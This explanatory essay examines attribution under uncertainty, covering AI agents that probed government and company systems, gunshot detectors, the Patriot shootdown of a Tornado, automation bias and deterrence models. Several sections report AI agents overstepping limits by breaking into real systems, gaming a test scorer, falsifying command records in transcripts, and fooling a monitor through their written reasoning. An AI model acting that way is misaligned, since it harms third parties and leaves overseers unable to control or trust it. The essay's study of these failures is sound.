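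Cable and colleagues attributed two of the attempts to the swarm from the German wiki, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. One was against Data USA, a public statistics site, and the other was against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The attempts took place on 20 and 21 June. The Australian link is easy to check because *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a wiki page from 21 June on which an agent asks the others for a particular set of prescription figures from the institute. Few people would want those figures or ask for them on a dormant German programming wiki, so a coincidence is unlikely.

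The third target was the University of New Mexico's digital library. The attempt came on 25 and 26 May, just after the agents had started posting on the wiki. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* that it had some similarities with the other two. Cable and colleagues still did not attribute it to OpenAI. This was sensible, because similar tactics are weaker evidence of a shared origin when the attackers are AI agents than when they are people. When a website blocks access to a file, agents from several developers may well try the same methods in the same order.

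The Australian attribution was confirmed the day the study appeared, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had got into government websites and OpenAI acknowledged it. The public records had been enough to identify the developer, but they made the incident look milder than it was. Cable and colleagues had found no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, though they warned that their records were incomplete. According to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*, the agent had obtained non-public data. Majid and colleagues, who spent 48 hours on public evidence alone, also found that some records were erased or inaccessible.

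A week later Transluce published more cases, with the same mixture of confidence and restraint, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The best evidence concerns a US Department of Education site that received more than 200,000 requests on 17 June. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted a single question about school counsellors and bullying in a published test of web research. Google wrote the test, so an analyst who recognised only the question might have suspected Google, but any developer can use the test.

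Cable and colleagues had 899 requests about divorce records from 1905 to 1911 as evidence of some clumsy attempted attacks on Canada's national archive. The methods and dates of the attempts resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### Comments in Russian

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end without a person in the loop. Unlike OpenAI's escaped agents, this system was built by people to carry out attacks. The analysts concluded that the builders spoke Russian, but the analysts did not name a group or state.

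*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the conclusion that the hackers spoke Russian rests on Russian comments in the code. One comment, in a settings file, is an instruction to enter access keys there rather than in a chat. This is somewhat better evidence than a stray Russian word, because it is a practical instruction and whoever wrote it expected the user to read Russian. The comment could still have been planted to mislead investigators. Language models will also write comments in any language on request, so the language of the comments now shows less about the programmer than it used to.

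Even if the comments are genuine, they may identify whoever wrote the tool rather than whoever ran it, as with Turla and the Iranian tools. Data on the attackers' server showed that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, which does little to identify them. This evidence supports little more than the description "Russian-speaking". Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and most Russian-speaking hackers don't work for a government.

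### What a developer can see

In all these cases, outsiders had to work from the traces the agents left on other people's machines. A developer that runs the model can have records of the account or experiment that started each agent, the instructions it received, every command it issued and often the reasoning it wrote down. These records matter more as attackers hand over their work to AI. Analysts used to tell groups apart by their habits, but one model may work for a spy, a thief and a test engineer on the same day and behave in much the same way for each. The developer can use its logs to tell which of them gave the instructions.

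Logs also preserve things that the operator meant to hide. OpenAI once banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that were producing social media comments, mostly in English. Unlike readers of the comments, OpenAI could see that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told the model to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. It judged that the accounts "very likely" came from Russia. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI describes another set of accounts, whose operators posed as Americans but wrote their prompts in Chinese, and judges that they "likely" came from China. Both groups disguised their location with VPNs, so OpenAI still had to infer it. A careful impostor could also write prompts in a foreign language, though few people would think of planting evidence in a private chat.

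The logs of OpenAI's own agents also changed the account of their motive. OpenAI first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Between 29 July and 16 August, the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Evidence on Hugging Face's servers could not easily have shown this motive.

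This evidence also has weaknesses. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information, although METR reports that, apart from exceptions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The data left out a small fraction of the agents' activity. The three investigators had far too much data to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

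The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some had also worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. These agents were trying to fool a test, but the same trick would mislead an investigator. A log is therefore safest when the agent can't write to it, and more convincing when it agrees with the victim's own records.

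The other difficulty is that the developer may be the culprit. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before the researchers published, and that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Either way, outsiders had to find the wiki themselves, and they could do so only because the agents had written on public pages.

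Some attacks will leave no logs with any AI developer, because attackers can run downloadable models on their own computers. Hugging Face did this with GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack on the company, after commercial models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. None of the data left Hugging Face's systems, and an attacker could keep data private in the same way. The system that Google described used both commercial and local models, so a commercial provider's logs would cover only part of what it did.

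### When nobody gave the order

OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributes the attack to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It describes its models' actions as unintended. If so, we can say which machines the attack came from and who operated them, but not who sponsored it, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own machines in a test and nobody ordered the break-in.

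Over a few months in 2026, AI agents probed websites of the White House, the US Departments of War and Justice, and the Australian and Canadian governments. They were apparently looking up prescription figures, school statistics and century-old divorces because their tasks required it. An analyst who inferred a motive from the list of targets could go badly wrong, since a hostile intelligence service would be a natural first suspect. The exact data an agent asks for can be a better clue than the importance of the site. A spy might want a health ministry's files, but only an agent working on a test question would send thousands of requests for one ratio of counsellors to bullied pupils.

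No human ordered the attack, but the agents had a goal and pursued it deliberately, in whatever sense a model can. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. An investigator won't find a person who chose Hugging Face as a target. Threatening to retaliate would not have deterred the attack, because nobody at OpenAI was deciding whether to carry it out. Pressure on the developer can still make another attack less likely by giving it a reason to contain its models properly.

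The attacker's identity also affects what a victim should do after learning it. A spy service that learns it has been identified will probably deny involvement and change its tools. OpenAI stopped the tests, shut the models down and shared what it knew. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed its models' past activity and began notifying the owners of affected sites. This reverses the usual process of attribution by starting from a known source and finding its victims, so it can reach people who never noticed an attack.

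## What happens when people and machines act on an identification

Poland had a day to find out whose missile had landed at Przewodów. On the night of 22 March 2003, an American crew operating a Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether an object on their radar was a missile heading for them. They fired and hit a Tornado, a British attack jet returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew.

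### One minute in Kuwait

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began descending towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

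The crew then checked the object with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no reply. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, and there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

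The lack of an IFF reply was weak evidence of a missile. Suppose that for every real missile, 1,000 friendly aircraft fly in a way that fits the criteria, and that IFF fails on 2% of aircraft. Missiles never reply, so there would be 20 silent aircraft for each silent missile, and the probability that a silent object is a missile would be 1/21, or about 5%. The software had also used the missing reply to classify the object, so anyone who took it as confirmation of the symbol on the screen would have counted the same evidence twice.

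The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, though waiting might have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

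US investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed their rules and counted those rules among the causes.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. The other two of the eleven engagements in the board's summary were against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and another that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and they killed three airmen.

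Such a high share is possible even if the system rarely makes a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. The board's summary mentions no attack by a real anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every such warning was false, however good the software was.

The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more control by operators, along with new software, displays and training. The software, displays and training matter because a person did decide to fire at the Tornado, and the crew had little to go on besides the machine's label and an unanswered query.

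### Gunshots that nobody can confirm

Police use of gunshot detectors provides far more cases to study than Patriot does. ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses sound ranging to locate gunfire in cities. When its software flags a possible gunshot, a SoundThinking employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun offence in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The records lack an outcome for 8,346 alerts. The share is 10.9% if those alerts are excluded, and would be only 26% even if all of them had led to evidence of a gun offence.

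Finding a gun offence doesn't confirm that there was a gunshot, though, because officers who respond to a firework may find someone carrying an illegal gun. They may also find nothing after a real shot.

The inspector general also found evidence that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some Chicago officers saw the people there. In reports explaining why they had stopped someone, officers sometimes cited the general number of alerts in the area instead of a particular one. If many of those alerts were false, officers were treating the system's errors as a reason to suspect people who lived nearby.

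The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, found that of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and classified the other 771 (82%) as unconfirmed, meaning they could not tell either way. If the police were right about the confirmed and unfounded alerts, between 13% and 95% of the 940 alerts were real shootings.

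New York's contract with the company set a target of 90%, but on a different measure:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{alerts sent}}{\text{alerts sent} + \text{known shootings missed}}$$

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, and the police knew of 30 shootings for which it had sent none. Its score was therefore 105/135, or 78%. This score counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised it to 90%. If 20% of the 105 alerts were real, which was the highest citywide share in any month the auditors sampled, the system would have detected 21 of 51 known shootings, or 41%.

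The police objected that the auditors counted only what officers found at the scene and that later evidence might confirm more shootings, but the police don't track whether it does. They also argued that the alerts bring help sooner. On average, officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after an emergency call about shots outdoors, and nobody had called about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Sending someone to check an alert can therefore be worthwhile even if the alerts are often wrong.

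SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* correctly points out that missing evidence does not prove an alert false, since a gunman may pick up his cartridge cases and witnesses may leave before the police arrive. But it doesn't prove the alert true either. The company says that only 0.5% of its alerts are false, citing an outside firm, and that its overall accuracy is above 97%. In June 2023, New York's officers positively identified ten times that share of alerts as unfounded. Any such figure depends on how the analysts treat alerts that nobody could confirm or refute. If they count those alerts as correct unless a customer complains, the error rate will be low even if many of them were caused by fireworks.

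SoundThinking also argues that each alert is itself evidence, because the police can listen to the recording. That is true, but the software and the company's reviewer have already judged the same recording, so playing it again can't confirm their judgement the way a cartridge case can.

Newer evaluations have compared alerts with other records. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, by Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice, examined 52 serious incidents in Durham, North Carolina. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, and people made emergency calls about 50. The same centre studied alerts in nearby Fayetteville that had no matching emergency call and, according to CityView, could link at most 24% of them to confirmed gunfire. SoundThinking cites a 2025 evaluation in Cleveland as evidence that its system detects and locates gunfire accurately.

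| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (Chicago) | Dispatches after which officers recorded a gun offence | What caused the other alerts |
| 13% (New York, June 2023) | Alerts that police confirmed at the scene | How many of the unconfirmed 82% were real |
| 90% (New York's target) | Alerts sent, as a share of alerts plus known misses | Whether the alerts were real |
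| 0.5% (SoundThinking) | Alerts classed as false | How many unresolved alerts were false |
| 50% (Durham) | Serious incidents that produced an alert | How many alerts were false |

In New York, the company's reviewers dismiss most of the sounds that the sensors pick up, so they do more than approve what the software sends them. But they must decide in less than a minute, using only the recording and its waveform. The officer who goes to the street corner is the first person who could find evidence the software didn't have.

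### Advice and second thoughts

Experimenters can vary the machine's advice to find out what people would have decided without it, which inquiries and audits cannot show.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI were prone to automation bias, or relying too much on automated advice, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the way the AI was described also affected the results.

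Following advice becomes a problem when people follow bad advice as readily as good. The survey participants had nothing to lose, so the results are only a rough guide to how a missile crew would behave. Greater familiarity with AI might make a crew more careful, but the Patriot crew's training had taught them to trust their system.

Training in AI does not seem to remove the risk. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors a language model's advice on six cases. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice, because the study had no group that worked without advice.

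In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

### Agents that attacked the wrong company

AI agents can also stick to their own mistaken identifications. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In each test, the instructions described a fictional target and said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

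In all four runs of its test, Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of the time attacking the intended target without success, then found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded user data and deleted records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic's researchers interrupted replays to ask whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none.

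The researchers then replayed the situation with changes to what the model saw. Without changes, it acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were only reading. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's mistake was about permission, so better evidence about whose machine it was would not have protected the company.

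An OpenAI model made a similar mistake. OpenAI (2026) reports that an outside tester, Irregular, gave a fictional target a name that happened to match a real web domain. Another configuration error left the test connected to the internet. The model broke into the real website, apparently through a basic flaw, and found and used credentials to operate it.

Claude Mythos 5 had much more evidence that something was wrong. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was a simulation.

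Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody had asked the model this question then, and it didn't address it in 27% of its actions. But it treated the output as part of the simulation in the other 72%.

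Doubt didn't necessarily change the model's behaviour either. Just before it committed to the upload, the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went on acting outside the test in about 45% of replays, as before. In another replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, though it had learned nothing new. An unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet did stop the upload by the original route, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

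We should be careful about calling this a mistaken belief. In July 2026 Anthropic said its models seemed to attack real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. In another set of tests, agents targeted real people and organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not be certain when those agents understood that their actions were real (*Incident Report*, 2026).

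### When a second look adds information

Anthropic also gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor, an AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

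Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and its actions alone did not look suspicious enough. A checker therefore seems to need to examine the evidence first and then read the explanation.

The value of a check depends on how differently the checker treats right and wrong answers. Suppose a machine's identifications are right 80% of the time, and two people each review them.

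| | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Agrees with the machine overall | Answers right after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with only the machine's display | 98% | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| Reviewer with separate evidence | 90% | 20% | 76% | 95% |

The first reviewer adds almost nothing. The second cuts the errors among approved answers from one in five to about one in twenty, but also rejects a tenth of the right ones. An organisation that judged its reviewers by how often they agreed with the machine would prefer the first. It can tell them apart only by slipping in identifications it knows are wrong and counting how many each reviewer catches.

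A reviewer without separate evidence can still help by reading the machine's evidence differently, as ShotSpotter's listeners do when they reject sounds that the software flagged as possible gunshots. This works best if reviewers form a view before they see the machine's result. It works badly if they have learned to trust the machine, or if they look for the same features and make the same mistakes.

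They also need the time and authority to say no. In the most serious case AISI describes, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer, who could examine the code itself, refused. Nothing terrible would have happened if the decision had taken another day.

The Patriot crew had only one minute and a silent radio, so they could do little more than accept the machine's label. People had a better chance to catch the error before the battery was switched on, when they could have compared its criteria for identifying missiles with the weapons Iraq was known to have.

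## When a probability is enough to act on

A defender who isn't certain who attacked has to weigh the risk of hitting the wrong party against the risk of failing to respond to the right one. How sure the defender needs to be depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is guilty, *C*<sub>wrong</sub> the cost of responding against an innocent party and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of not responding to a guilty one. The expected loss from responding is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>wrong</sub>, and the expected loss from holding back is *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Responding has the smaller expected loss when

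$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If the costs are 9 and 1, the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5.

The formula doesn't determine the costs. A commander thinking mainly of his own soldiers would set them differently than the people who live beside the suspected mortar would. If those residents put the ratio at 99 to 1, the threshold is 99%. The costs also depend on the situation. For a patrol under fire, *C*<sub>miss</sub> might rise from 1 to 4, lowering the threshold to 69%, but only if firing back would stop the shelling.

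Overconfidence can lead a defender to respond when holding back would be better. Suppose a system states 95% confidence in attributions that are right only 70% of the time, and that the loss is 9 for responding to a wrong attribution and 1 for holding back when the attribution is right. A defender who believes the 95% expects to lose 0.45 by responding and 0.95 by holding back, so they respond. The true expected loss is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from responding and 0.7 from holding back.

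Understating the probability does less harm here. If the system states 70% but is right 95% of the time, the defender doesn't respond and loses 0.95 on average instead of 0.45. An error doesn't change the decision if the stated and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. For example, a system that states 99% and is right 95% of the time still leads to the correct response.

### Waiting for better evidence

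The defender can often wait and learn more. Suppose a radar's estimate of a mortar's position is 80% likely to be right, and a drone can check it. The drone confirms the position 90% of the time when the mortar is there and 5% of the time when it isn't.

With the same losses as before, firing now has an expected loss of 1.8 and never firing has one of 0.8. If the army waits and fires only after the drone confirms the target, it misses the mortar 8% of the time and hits the wrong place 1% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself adds less than 0.63 to the loss.

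Mortar crews move, though, so the last column of the table assumes an 80% chance that the crew leaves before the drone arrives. It also assumes that anyone at a wrongly identified place stays there.

| Probability that the radar is right | Fire now | Never fire | Wait, crew stays | Wait, crew probably leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

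At a 95% probability that the target is right, the army should wait if the crew will stay and fire at once if the crew will probably leave. At 80%, firing at once is the worst choice in either case. A short deadline makes waiting less useful, but it doesn't make a doubtful target safer to hit.

A state answering a hack is usually closer to the "crew stays" column, because a foreign intelligence service will still be there next month. A few weeks' delay usually does less harm than punishing the wrong country, and the victim can shut the intruder out in the meantime. Waiting still has drawbacks, because internet providers delete records and a late response may do less to discourage the next attack.

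In the spring of 2026, the US military nearly acted too soon in a case that didn't involve an attack. During the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to an intelligence report. The report was false (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle (2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). A cargo ship is slow and fairly easy to follow, so another day of checking would probably have carried little risk.

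### Responses that can be undone

The threshold depends on the response as well as the evidence. The costs below are invented.

| Response | Cost if the alarm or attribution is wrong | Cost of not responding if it is right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take cover | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Block an internet address for an hour | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Return fire | 9 | 1 | 90% |

In the earlier example of a quiet sector, only 11% of the Q-53's alerts in short-range mode were real. That is enough to justify taking cover, but far too low to justify firing. People can also take cover without knowing who fired.

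A defender can stop a reversible response once better evidence arrives, so the harm from a mistake depends on how quickly someone notices it. An administrator can unblock an address after one phone call, but whether the block is reversible depends partly on what happens before then. Even a short block could do permanent harm if the address belongs to a hospital, and software that blocks thousands of addresses at once can do a lot of damage in an hour.

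### Attackers who hide behind each other

So far, the probability has come from evidence that doesn't change with the defender's rule. Real attackers can find out how a defender responds and change their behavior. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this as a game between one defender and several possible attackers.

At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all the evidence about whether an attack occurred and who was behind it. The signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker. The defender then decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

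Each attacker gains some amount *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* from punishing a guilty attacker and loses 1 − *y* from punishing an innocent one. Putting these into the formula for the threshold gives

$$\frac{1-y}{(1-y)+y} = 1-y$$

so a defender with *y* = 0.1 retaliates when it is more than 90% sure.

A potential attacker will attack if *x* is larger than the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation. A state that gets punished for everyone's attacks has less reason to refrain from its own, because attacking adds less to its risk.

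The main result is that one aggressive attacker makes it easier for the others to escape punishment. Suppose a clue appears in 80% of group B's attacks and 20% of group A's. If the groups attack equally often, an attack with the clue is 80% likely to be B's, and a defender with a 75% threshold retaliates against B. If A starts attacking four times as often, an attack with the clue is only 50% likely to be B's, which is below the threshold, so B can attack without being punished. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

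This doesn't cause endless escalation, because suspicion depends on how often each group attacks relative to the others. If A and B both double their attacks, each is at least as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game has only one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own).

### When better evidence makes things worse

Better detection can weaken deterrence. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. Every Israeli attack it detects looks Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli. An attack that looks Israeli is therefore 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is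 certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity. As a result, the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

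AI agents could create a similar situation. *Synthetic APTs* argues that different attackers who use the same agents will leave similar traces. If so, better monitoring might reveal many more attacks without showing who carried them out.

Looking for certainty can also backfire, even with only one possible attacker. In another example, the United States discovers code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, an apparent attack from a North Korean server now looks more like a false alarm. The United States retaliates less often in those cases, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

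Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose source is clear, always help deterrence in the model. But a defender in the model may be better off not detecting an attack that it can't attribute confidently enough to punish. That is true only of deterrence, since a victim can't remove an intruder it hasn't detected.

Having a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure who attacked may choose it over the harsh response they would otherwise have used. This is a reason for caution about mild punishments, but not about taking cover or blocking traffic, since a defender can do either and still respond more strongly later.

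In an example with a weak signal and a strong one, a defender who can't commit to a policy in advance retaliates half the time after either. If the defender can commit, the best policy is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, which deters more attacks. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a version for policymakers by the same researchers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin is clear and forbearance when it isn't.

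The idea that attackers can hide behind each other rests on two fairly modest assumptions: the defender considers how often each suspect attacks, and attackers care about being punished. The examples in which better evidence backfires also assume that the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, and that the defender knows how often each of them attacks, which no real agency knows precisely. The numbers in those examples were chosen to show that the effect is possible, so they aren't evidence that it is common. The model also treats a mistaken retaliation as a fixed loss, which leaves out the possibility that the wrongly punished country strikes back and starts a war.

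### Knowing who did it and keeping quiet

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a simpler contest, the blame game, between one attacker and one victim. The attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, and the victim may or may not know whether it is.

If an uninformed victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains *g*. If it blames an invulnerable one, it loses *C*, perhaps because it looks weak when it can't follow up the accusation. Saying nothing costs *n*, which includes public anger at the lack of a response. The victim should blame the attacker if the probability that it is vulnerable exceeds

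$$v^* = \frac{C-n}{g+C}$$

With *C* = 9, *g* = 1 and *n* = 0, the threshold is 90%. If public anger raises *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 50%, although the victim has learned nothing new about the attacker.

This threshold applies to the chance that blame would work, not the chance that the suspect is guilty, so a victim can be certain who attacked and still sensibly say nothing. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Syria, which probably knew that Israel had destroyed its unfinished nuclear facility but didn't immediately accuse Israel.

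The game has three possible outcomes: no attack, an attack that the victim tolerates, and an attack followed by blame. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, so better attribution can't deter it. A vulnerable attacker will hold back if it thinks the victim is likely enough to know the truth, even when the victim is actually too unsure to blame it. If the attacker gains 2 from attacking and loses 10 from being blamed, it breaks even when the chance that the victim knows is 20%.

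The conclusion that attribution often doesn't deter depends on treating vulnerability as fixed. A victim may make an attacker vulnerable by seizing its money or arresting its hackers abroad. The model also has only one suspect, so its threshold leaves out the harm of accusing an innocent country, though Edwards and colleagues do discuss how an accident or a third party could turn two peaceful countries against each other.

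### Planting just enough evidence

If a government announces that it will retaliate once it is 90% sure who attacked, a forger knows how much evidence to plant. Suppose suspicion of the forger's rival starts at 20% and the clues are as strong as in the earlier example with an impostor. Two planted clues raise the probability to 94%, and a third raises it to just over 99%. If the government raised its threshold from 90% to 99%, the forger would therefore need only one more clue.

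An attacker can use the same threshold to hide. It only has to leave enough doubt to keep the probability that it was responsible below 90%.

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, forgers prefer to imitate rivals that attack often, because blaming them is plausible. Forgers also prefer rivals whose real attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such a rival is more convincing.

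Attackers might discover a secret threshold by making small attacks and seeing which ones bring a response. If software applies the threshold, an attacker who gets a copy of it can test forged evidence privately until it passes. Secrecy also makes it harder for allies or courts to check whether the defender followed its own rule, and easier for the defender to change the rule after an attack for political reasons.

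It can also weaken deterrence, because a threat works only if the attacker expects it. Some ambiguity may still be useful. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find that a defender can sometimes benefit from sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. But that result concerns the defender's capability, not its standard of evidence.

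A better defence is to include forgery in the probability calculation. Suppose the rival carries out 20 of every 100 attacks, and the analyst assumes that 5% of the other 80, or 4 attacks, copy the rival completely. No number of clues that a forger can copy can then raise the probability above 20/24, or about 83%. To reach 90%, the analyst would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as a record from hidden monitoring. The defender can then publish the threshold without revealing the monitoring.

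### Language models in simulated crises

Published crisis simulations from 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have tested how an AI behaves when it is unsure who attacked. The closest is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which the models knew who had acted but not whether the action was intentional.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all now old, play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Occasionally the software replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. That model was told this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

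Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models never told their opponents about them, and the opponents treated them as deliberate. An opponent that had seen many bluffs might reasonably have doubted a confession anyway. In real crises, too, a defender who correctly identifies the attacker can still respond disastrously by wrongly assuming the attack was intentional.

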